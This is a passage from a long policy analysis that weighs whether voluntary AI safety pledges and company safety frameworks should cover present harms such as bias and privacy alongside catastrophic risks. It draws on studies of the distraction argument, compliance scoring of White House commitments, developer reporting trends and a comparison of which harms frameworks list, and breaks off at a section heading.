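The further claim, about motive, is that companies talk about catastrophe to gain these benefits. The best-known evidence is Perrigo's (2023) *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, which revealed that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote in a September 2022 paper to European officials, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though it accepted that people could use the model in high-risk ways (Inquirer Technology, *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations*).

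This is good evidence that OpenAI resisted duties on a product it was already selling, but not that it used fears about future models to do so, since the quoted passage is about uses of an existing model. Swoboda and colleagues also think that raising such fears would be a risky way to resist regulation, because frightening politicians tends to produce more of it. They note that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products.

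Casper, an AI safety researcher, makes a subtler version of this argument in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe but objects to how leading companies describe the problem, which they present mainly as the technical problem of making AI systems follow the right goals. He finds this framing convenient for the companies, since solving the problem their way could bring them trillions of dollars. On this view, a company can sincerely worry about the danger and still prefer a definition of safety that serves its interests.

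Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raised a similar concern in the journal *Science*. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrowly technical approach and wanted researchers to study AI together with the society around it. The Stanford Center for Ethics in Society also reports his view that nobody can set a goal such as "safety" well without understanding incentives and power. If he is right, adding bias to a list of tests would not be enough, because the companies would still decide what the tests were for.

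### Pledges as one instrument among several

Defenders of the Seoul text can reply that a government may leave discrimination out of a pledge and still deal with it in other ways, as Britain said it would.

Most of the critics would agree that a pledge is not enough. Although the White House text named bias, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, responded that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) noted that the announcement gave no method for holding companies to their promises. Harris called the same commitments "an initial step" and pointed out that existing privacy and consumer laws already applied to AI companies. The people who signed the CDT statement wanted enforceable rules and complained about companies that "assign and mark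 their own homework".

Naming more harms in the Seoul commitments would therefore not have satisfied these critics. Fran Bennett, the Ada Lovelace Institute's interim director, objected to companies "determining what is safe and what is dangerous", according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. Her objection would still apply if the commitments named every harm Harris mentioned.

But the reply works only if the other instruments exist. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, objected that the white paper Britain was relying on "makes no regulatory changes", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Without a working law against automated discrimination, a campaigner may have nothing to quote to a company except a sentence in its pledge.

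## The case for covering both kinds of harm together

Some researchers think it is a mistake to separate present harms from severe risks. In their view, the two often have the same causes, and small harms can build up into large ones. Defenders and critics of the Seoul text mostly agree that the two are separate subjects, and many also assume that they compete for attention. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, which researchers have begun to test.

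### One definition of AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for defining AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that the field is often treated as if it were only about catastrophes caused by future systems. They are writing about research, not pledges, but the Seoul commitments similarly separate severe risks from societal ones.

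They argue first that this line separates problems with a common cause. The text in a language model's training data leads it to produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb. They also describe many catastrophic risks as "scaled up" versions of problems that specialists in social harms already study. An AI-aided collapse of democracy, for example, would be a larger version of the AI-aided distortion of elections.

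A developer can train a model to refuse both a request for a bomb recipe and a request for a racist joke, but this example does not extend to all discrimination. The model has no reason to refuse when a letting agency asks it to rank tenants, yet the ranking may be biased by patterns spread across millions of ordinary documents, which nobody could simply delete.

The second argument is about results. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a research community that ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent with one that considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. The second community would automatically pass over some useful projects, and governments would not hear from the experts who work on them. It would also favour researchers who claim that their findings will apply to future models over those who run much the same experiments on present models without making that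 claim.

This argument is partly circular. A community that correctly ranked projects by the harm they prevent would obviously do well, but nobody can rank them confidently, and specialists may achieve more by concentrating on one problem. The argument is more convincing for a pledge by a large company, which can employ experts on pathogens and experts on recruitment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and recommend that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

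### How small harms might add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the "decisive" route, one extremely capable system causes the disaster abruptly. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies and governments until they can no longer survive a shock. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

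To illustrate the second route, she imagines the world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, while years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Countries are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

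The story has two weaknesses as a case for adding present harms to a pledge. First, its trigger, a simultaneous attack on power grids on three continents, would already be on almost anyone's list of severe risks, and the smaller harms mainly make recovery more difficult. Second, discrimination appears only in the background, as profiling by surveillance systems, and the final sequence of events would be much the same without it. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications.

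She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does not explain why the collapse would be permanent.

Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. She acknowledges that researchers still need methods for identifying when disruptions become critical and for calculating how small risks combine. Until then, the accumulative route is a plausible hypothesis with no estimated probability.

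### From recommender systems to a worse pandemic

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more modest claim. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. War between great powers is a common example. They suggest several ways in which existing AI could be a risk factor, including a chain that runs from social media to pandemics:

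1. Social media companies use AI recommender systems to choose what people see, and tune them to hold attention.
2. Emotional material holds attention well, so the systems promote it, including false claims.
3. False claims about a disease reduce trust in the authorities that are trying to control it.
4. People with less trust are less willing to accept vaccines, masks or quarantine.
5. The disease infects more people than it otherwise would.
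6. If the disease is deadly enough, the extra infections turn a serious pandemic into an existential catastrophe.

The first two steps have the most support, and the paper cites a good deal of research on them. For the next two, it points to the misinformation and anti-vaccine conspiracy theories that circulated on social media during the Covid-19 pandemic. These steps are plausible, but the paper does not measure how much distrust comes from recommender systems and how much from politicians, television or friends. The fifth step follows fairly easily if the fourth is right. The last is speculative because it depends on a disease much worse than Covid-19.

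Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also suggest that someone might use AI to engineer such a disease, though they call this "admittedly speculative". They map the chains in a diagram without putting numbers on any of the links, and say that conclusions drawn from it about which effects of AI matter most are "speculative at best".

The middle of the chain could matter even if misinformation changes only a few people's behaviour. Suppose each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity, and a vaccine gives complete protection. If 70% of people accept it, each case leads to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new cases, and the outbreak shrinks. If misinformation reduces acceptance to 60%, each case leads to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new cases, and the outbreak grows. After ten rounds of infection, 1,000 initial cases would become about 350 in the first population and about 6,200 in the second. These figures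 are invented, but real epidemics do have a tipping point of this kind.

A pledge about catastrophic risk applies even if the chain of events ends in millions of deaths rather than extinction, and that last step is much easier to believe.

But the Seoul text's method is poorly suited to this chain. A recommender system is not a general-purpose model, so it probably falls outside the definition of frontier AI. Even if chatbots spread the false claims instead, the damage would come from many systems over several years, and it might never push any single model across a threshold.

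For the decisive route, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. For the accumulative route, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. On this view, a pledge should cover accumulating harms mainly through testing and publication, which would be more useful than a promise to stop because someone outside the company could add up the results.

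### Three experiments on distraction

Even if the two kinds of harm are connected, talking about one might draw attention away from the other. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this complaint, urging people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans. The second had 1,500 participants from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and happened to begin on 21 May, the day companies made the Seoul commitments. The third took place in June with 4,800 Americans.

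Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. The first group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second's were about its immediate dangers, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

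Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. A dash means they did not report a result.

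| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential threats, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When the third experiment also used a ten-point scale for this question, the increase was no longer significant after adjustment. If the headlines had distracted people, the other three rows should show falls. The only fall, of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly missed significance after adjustment (P = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the first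 experiment, the headlines raised concern about immediate harms.

In the third experiment, people in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the possible impact of the two about equally.

This is good evidence against a large, consistent distraction effect on individuals, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Reading five headlines is also very different from following the news for three years. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

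### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects on investment, policy debate, companies and politicians. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would cause distraction. Their answers are roughly as follows.

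| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence that it does. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money could support work on both kinds of harm |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and promote self-regulation | Partly. Academics and campaigners are prominent too | Probably not. Executives already had power and resources | Possibly |
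| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Probably not. Companies seem to use other tactics, such as restrictive agreements with staff | To some extent, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Mostly not. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses | Evidence from California suggests not | In principle |

They reject the second premise because attention and resources are not always fixed. They cite evidence that internet searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, and that organisations working on it kept receiving funding, as concern about existential risk rose. They accept that the two concerns might sometimes conflict. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritise removing biased and toxic text from training data, which might do little to reduce existential risk.

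These replies weaken the general argument considerably, but the formal version requires critics to show all four effects when they could make their case with one. If politicians in a particular forum concentrated on future AI and neglected present harms, it would hardly matter whether investment had also risen.

Bletchley is arguably such a case. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasised existential risk, but think this is normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits prioritise global warming over habitat loss. The comparison explains the choice of subject, but many of Bletchley's priorities carried over into the Seoul commitments, so the choice also affected what companies promised.

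### Agendas, budgets and regulators' time

Critics of the narrow pledge often worry less about public opinion than about how institutions use their time and money. A person can become more concerned about weapons without becoming less concerned about bias, but a regulator that assigns 80 of its 100 staff to weapons has at most 20 left for bias. The regulator's priorities, or the remit of a public AI institute, could change completely while public opinion stayed the same. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi were not designed to detect such a change.

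Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that a "visibility gap" separates the harms researchers document from the risks that leading governance initiatives discuss. They reviewed 167 papers, mostly academic, on the risks of foundation models, the large models on which companies build products such as chatbots, and sorted the harms into 14 categories. About 40% of the papers raised concerns about bias and stereotypes, about 20% discussed misinformation or malicious use, and about 10% discussed environmental harm. Extreme scenarios received less attention.

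The review measures only the research side of the gap, because it did not analyse governance documents in the same way. It names both Bletchley and the G7's Hiroshima process as examples of an excessive focus on catastrophe. This fairly describes much of Bletchley, but not the Hiroshima code, which covers both kinds of harm. The number of papers on a harm also reflects how much researchers study it, which may differ from how much people suffer from it.

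The news media help set political agendas, and there is some evidence on which AI risks they cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles about AI risk with the academic papers in an MIT risk database. The news focused more than the papers on tangible harms to society, such as economic and environmental damage, misuse and misinformation. Misuse ranked second among the risks in the news and third in the papers. This makes it harder to argue that stories about extinction have crowded present harms out of the news, although it does not show what regulators or ministers were working on.

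Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. These problems included cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. The Lords thought catastrophic risks were less likely but did not rule them out.

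Talking about present harms may even help win support for rules on catastrophic ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. The paper also reports that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. It argues that campaigners who fear a catastrophe should talk about everyday concerns, because this could create public demand for broader regulation.

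People at advocacy and campaign organisations wrote the paper, and a good response to a message does not guarantee political action. But if they are right, a pledge that names harms people recognise might attract more public scrutiny than one that covers only severe risks, and so put more pressure on companies to keep all of its promises.

None of this settles what happens inside institutions. A better test would compare the staff, money and legislative time a government gave to each kind of harm before and after it took up catastrophic risk. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether one had displaced the other or, for example, a new government had different priorities.

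### Priorities in a broad pledge

An obvious objection to covering everything is that a list of every harm sets no priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a broad definition still allows people to rank their work. Projects on catastrophic harm would no longer come first automatically, but they could still come first if they were likely to prevent the most harm. (Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that they would not.)

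Ranking by merit is sensible but difficult. Suppose a company can afford one more project. Better bias testing would prevent 2,000 wrongful job rejections a year. A new safeguard would halve the chance of a biological attack that would kill a million people. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the safeguard saves 50 lives a year on average. If it is 1 in a million, the safeguard saves an average of one life every two years. The ranking depends on a probability that nobody knows, and on how many wrongful rejections are as bad as one death.

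A company has reason to do some work on many harms, even if it spends most of its money on a few. If it already has 50 people working on biological weapons and nobody working on bias, its first bias tester may well achieve more than its fifty-first weapons specialist. Testing a model with paired CVs is also much cheaper than running a laboratory study with volunteers.

A pledge could reflect this by setting different duties for different harms. Companies might promise to test for a fairly long list of harms and publish the results, but set thresholds and a stop condition for only a few. British officials recommended a similar combination before Bletchley. Such a pledge would answer much of Karnofsky's concern about cost, because the expensive tests would apply only to those few harms.

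Someone would still have to choose the harms for the short list, and under a voluntary pledge that would probably be the company. It might choose only harms that most companies already track, but it would also have to publish what it found about discrimination.

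## What companies tested and reported under the broad pledges

All sixteen companies that accepted the White House commitments promised to publish a discussion of their new models' societal risks, such as bias. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that seven had done so for their main model by the end of 2024. Their study is the most detailed evidence on whether companies act on the harms a pledge names, but it can't show what those companies would have done without a pledge.

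### Thirty indicators for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

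The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30. Apple scored lowest, with four, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

That average is slightly inflated because eight companies had no flagship model that makes sound or images, and they automatically received all four points for labelling such content. Without those 32 points, companies met exactly half of the remaining indicators. The eight companies that did make such models scored about 84% on labelling, higher than the average for any other promise. Most of them were already helping to run an industry body that sets labelling standards, so they had business reasons to keep this promise.

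The indicators most relevant to particular harms produced these results:

| Evidence the company published | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security | 7 |
| Red-teaming in all five areas the White House listed | 2 |
| Discussion of societal risks, such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations for severe risks | 5 |
| Steps to advance privacy | 10 |
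| Steps to protect children | 11 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI received the point for red-teaming in all five areas. Anthropic's point may be undeserved because the evidence cited for it does not mention self-replication, although the company reported tests for self-replication elsewhere.

Four other companies came close to earning the point. Amazon and Meta showed no red-teaming for self-replication or for what a model can do when it operates other software. Google's testing did not cover operating other software, and Microsoft's did not cover self-replication. None of the four lost the point over bias. Amazon, for example, described red-teaming for fairness and privacy.

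Companies gave more attention to present harms, such as bias, than to exotic ones, such as self-replication, probably because researchers had been testing language models for bias for years, whereas tests for self-replication were new. Although the pledge named self-replication, most signatories did not publish a test for it within 17 months.

### Published results on bias and severe risks

Wang and colleagues counted a company's "safety evaluations" only if they targeted severe risks, such as CBRN weapons or child safety, and not just toxicity and bias. Readers can therefore see which companies reported on both kinds of harm.

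| | Reported on severe risks | No sufficient report on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported on societal risks** | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Cohere, IBM, Nvidia |
| **No sufficient report on societal risks** | Meta | Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |

Half the companies had no sufficient report on either severe or societal risks. Four of the five that reported on severe risks also reported on societal ones, so there is little sign here that work on one displaced work on the other. Companies with large safety teams probably do more of both.

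The clearest contrast is between Meta and Cohere, which had made nearly the same promises but kept different parts of them. Meta's model card for Llama 3.3 (the document describing the model and its tests) covered cybersecurity, child safety and CBRN risks but not fairness or bias. Cohere's card for Command R+ gave results for toxicity and bias but nothing on CBRN.

The count of seven doesn't exactly match the number of companies that reported on bias. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point because it assessed CBRN risks and effects on different occupations, while Meta missed the point despite its own work on CBRN. Some of the nine companies that missed it could also argue that they owed no such report. For example, the promise Microsoft signed in July 2023 covers only models more powerful than any then on the market, but the company was judged on Phi-4, a fairly small model.

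The study's indicators also leave out the promise to prioritise research on bias and discrimination. The four indicators for that commitment cover trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and children. Adobe had published research on fairness but received no points for it, because the scorers did not count it as safety research. The study therefore provides little evidence of whether companies did the research on discrimination they had promised.

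### Vague promises about children and privacy

Companies scored better on protecting children and privacy than on addressing almost any other harm, mainly because the standard was low. The White House signatories "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, but Wang and colleagues could not tell what would count as doing either.

"Protecting children" might mean stopping a model from generating sexual abuse material or supervising how young children use a chatbot, and the two call for quite different work. The scorers chose the first meaning and mostly gave the point to companies that worked with organisations such as Thorn, which combats child sexual abuse. Meta earned the point this way, even though the encryption on its messaging services prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation there. A company could earn the point without doing anything to stop its chatbot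 from giving a 12-year-old dangerous advice.

For privacy, the scorers looked for efforts to reduce risks from users' prompts or stored data. Apple qualified with its privacy research and a cloud system designed to keep AI requests private. OpenAI qualified with a document explaining how it tries to limit the personal information its models learn and reveal. Both efforts count equally because the indicator is yes-or-no, though they involve very different amounts of work.

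Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere, and came to doubt whether such high-level promises mean much. Their doubts support the objection that naming a harm achieves little unless someone specifies what the company should do about it.

### Developers' reports on bias from 2023 to 2025

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) covered a longer period and included many developers that had signed no pledge. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, mostly by outside researchers. They scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation, and 3 enough detail for a reader to understand the test.

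Of the 186 release reports, 125 contained nothing on bias and 154 contained nothing on privacy. The next table averages the paper's quarterly figures over longer periods, weighted by the number of models.

| Model released | Models | Average for bias | Average for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| July–December 2023 | 23 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| January–June 2024 | 33 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
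| July–December 2024 | 41 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| January–June 2025 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.64 |

Reporting on bias held steady for a year after the White House commitments and then fell by about two-thirds. The fall began just after the Seoul summit, but the narrower pledge made there may not have caused it, because the mix of developers changes from one period to the next and many of them had signed neither text. The rebound in the last row depends on only 11 models.

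Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported thoroughly on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Meta had released all three earlier models before it signed the White House commitments, so its reporting on bias was more thorough before it signed a pledge that named bias than after. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

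They also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers or had helped to run them. One, at a for-profit company, said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies focus on toxic output because it threatens their reputation more than bias does, which fits what the Ada Lovelace Institute heard in its own interviews. These accounts suggest that some of the decline was deliberate, though ten people are too few to represent the industry.

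### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers reported much of what developers left out. Their evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail across the seven subjects, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. For example, Alibaba's ten release reports contained nothing on bias, but Reuel and colleagues found 15 outside evaluations of bias in its models, with an average score of 2.8.

The comparison exaggerates how careless developers are. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for work on these subjects, so a study of bias naturally covered it, while a release report that skipped the subject scored 0. Going by the quarterly figures, the 61 release reports that covered bias averaged about 2.1. Developers' main failing was leaving the subject out rather than covering it badly.

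Leaving bias out of a pledge may do less damage than critics fear, because outsiders can do some of the testing without a company's help. Anyone with access to a released model can give it pairs of CVs and publish the results. But outsiders usually start after release, when a letting agency may already be using the model to rank tenants. They also concentrate on popular American and Chinese models, and they did far fewer evaluations on privacy (162) than on bias (465). Some facts, such as what data a company trained on, are available only from the company.

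Reuel and colleagues did not score reporting on biosecurity or similar dangers, so their figures show that developers wrote less about bias but not whether they wrote more about weapons.

### Answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire

Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report voluntarily on how they follow the Hiroshima code. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the first analysis of their answers, covers submissions from 20 organisations. These included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, Fujitsu and the Japanese telecommunications company NTT (OECD, 2025).

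The OECD asks on the form whether an organisation's public documents cover harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy, and whether they include the results of red-teaming. A company can therefore report that its documents cover discrimination without stating on the form how much its model discriminates.

Some organisations reported assessing risks to society as a whole, while others reported looking at particular applications, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Larger technology companies tend to focus on systemic risks and have more advanced methods. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, although thresholds aren't part of the Hiroshima code. Organisations also reported research on detecting bias and evaluating fairness.

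So the same companies described both kinds of work when a form asked about both. But the OECD's summary doesn't include how many tested for discrimination, privacy leaks or weapons risks, and the OECD acknowledges that the reports are sometimes hard to compare. Companies that sell to other businesses often disclose information through contracts, which the public can't see. The participants also strongly opposed any ranking of their reports, arguing that it might penalize honesty. Their concern is reasonable, since careful testing can make a company look worse, but without some comparison a company loses little by giving few details.

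The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In June 2026 the OECD (2026) presented a second version of the form and invited organisations to submit it by 1 September for the next review. Organisations that deploy AI can also submit this version, so it partly covers employers and letting agencies. IT-Online, a technology news site, reported that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. The OECD warns that taking part does not mean an organisation complies with other frameworks.

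### Evidence on the Canadian code

There is even less evidence about Canada's code. In November 2024, officials at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada prepared the industry minister to explain in Parliament how the code was reassuring Canadians. Their *Question Period Note* (2024) suggests answering that more than 30 organisations had signed the code and others were interested. It calls this growth a "testament" to the firms' commitment, but includes no example of a system that a signatory had tested, corrected or withheld.

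No public study appears to have scored the signatories as Wang and colleagues scored the White House companies. Doing so would be hard because many of the Canadian signatories are banks, telecommunications companies and other businesses that may not publish model cards. If a bank checks a chatbot for bias before customers use it, nobody outside the bank is likely to know.

Cohere is a partial exception. It signed the Canadian code in September 2023, and its later reports on bias fit the code's requirement to test for biased output. Cohere didn't report on CBRN risks, which also fits, because the code doesn't mention weapons. But Cohere also accepted the White House commitments that month, and they cover both bias and CBRN risks. Either document, or requests from customers, may have influenced its decision to report on bias.

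### Signatories compared with other developers

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies that had all made much the same promises. The scores ranged from 13% to 83%, so something other than the pledge explains most of the variation. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The study covered only signatories. A better test of whether naming a harm changes conduct would compare similar companies that had and had not signed a pledge naming bias.

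The sample from Reuel and colleagues includes developers that signed different texts, so their scores allow a rough comparison. The figures below weight each developer's average by its number of models.

| Developer | Models | Bias | Privacy | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the White House commitments | 81 | 1.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Signed only the Seoul commitments, in May 2024 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
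| All others | 80 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

At first sight this is impressive support for naming harms. Companies that had promised to report on bias scored more than four times as high on it as companies that had signed only in Seoul. (The safety frameworks that companies wrote to meet the Seoul commitments are separate documents.)

The last column is a reason for caution, because White House signatories also reported more than the other groups on environmental impact, which the White House text does not mention. These signatories are mostly large American companies, which may publish more about everything. The 81 models also include some from before July 2023, among them the ones on which Meta reported so well. The gap between White House signatories and the "others" is much wider for bias than for environmental impact. That could be because the pledge helped, or because American companies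 were already more used to testing for bias.

Salesforce said it had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because the company did not make clear which risks they covered. The exercises may have included bias, weapons or neither. For most of the White House commitments, companies did not promise to publish proof. A missing report is stronger evidence of a broken promise where the company promised to publish, as with societal risks, because it can't keep that promise in private.

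One developer interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". That list does not include voluntary pledges, although a pledge could still work indirectly, for example if customers began to ask about it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments like these, listing what they did about each one. They particularly want to know whether companies changed their behaviour or were already doing what they promised.

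## Which harms the companies' safety frameworks cover

The Seoul commitments let each company decide which risks are severe, and most companies chose biological weapons and cyberattacks. In December 2025, METR listed the dangers that each of the twelve published frameworks covers. Eleven cover biological weapons. Only Google and Nvidia cover manipulation, and only Cohere and Nvidia cover discrimination.

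### Eight frameworks compared

The table shows which harms eight of the original Seoul signatories cover. OpenAI's row is based on its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026. Google's row is based on its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and the other six rows rely on METR's survey. Anthropic's row describes version 2.2 of its policy. The company had reached version 3.4 by the time of METR's *Published company policies*, so its coverage may have changed.

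| Company | CBRN | Cyberattack | Loss of control or automated AI research | Manipulation | Discrimination or other present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 and 2026) | Yes, with thresholds for biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Exploratory, no threshold | No |
| Google (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploratory threshold | No |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Yes | Under study, no threshold | Automated research | No | No |
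| Meta (December 2025) | Chemical and biological | Yes | Only as an aid to other dangerous capabilities | No | Large-scale fraud |
| Microsoft (December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI (December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere (December 2025) | No | Malware | No | No | Illegal discrimination, child sexual exploitation |
| G42 (December 2025) | Biological | Yes | No | No | No |

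"No" means that the company's framework does not list the harm, though the company may still work on it elsewhere. Google, for example, leaves other risks to its wider "responsibility and safety practices".

Automated AI research is in the same column as loss of control because companies fear that AI could improve faster than people can supervise it. OpenAI's highest threshold for automated AI research is a model that can produce one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

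Meta's entry for fraud is unusual because fraud is a present harm. Under cybersecurity, Meta lists widespread economic damage from automated scams as an outcome it wants to prevent. One example is "pig butchering", in which a criminal befriends someone online over weeks and then steals their savings through a fake investment. The threshold concerns a model that could run the whole scam for much less than it costs on the black market. A harm made up of many individual losses can therefore have a threshold, as British officials suggested before Bletchley, if a company is willing to add the losses together.

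In April 2026, Google extended its framework to harm that would be significant but not severe by introducing "tracked capability levels." These levels apply to CBRN weapons and to models that might evade human control, both of which the framework already covered.

### Discrimination in Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks

Cohere interpreted "severe" quite differently from the other signatories. According to METR, Cohere's framework covers malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code and any output that leads to "an illegal discriminatory outcome". The list does not include biological weapons. This matches Cohere's model reports, which gave results for bias but not for CBRN risks.

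METR describes Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks as emphasising the risks of particular fields of use, whereas most of the others concentrate on catastrophe. Cohere has a good case for this choice because it sells mainly to businesses, whose staff are much more likely to use a model to sort CVs than to make a nerve agent.

METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting development or deployment in Cohere's framework. Cohere has promised to manage the risk of discrimination but has not said how much risk would stop a release. This approach is closer to the White House commitments than to the method the companies agreed to in Seoul, and it's doubtful whether a framework without thresholds fully keeps the Seoul promise.

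Nvidia, which joined the commitments in 2025, lists "unlawful discrimination at-scale" alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and manipulation. METR found that Nvidia's framework includes a condition for halting development but no capability thresholds. Nvidia's is the only one of the twelve frameworks that both lists discrimination and includes any such condition, but METR does not report whether the condition applies to discrimination.

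Both companies' frameworks cover only illegal discrimination. This gives them an existing standard, but one that varies between countries and weakens whenever the law does.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

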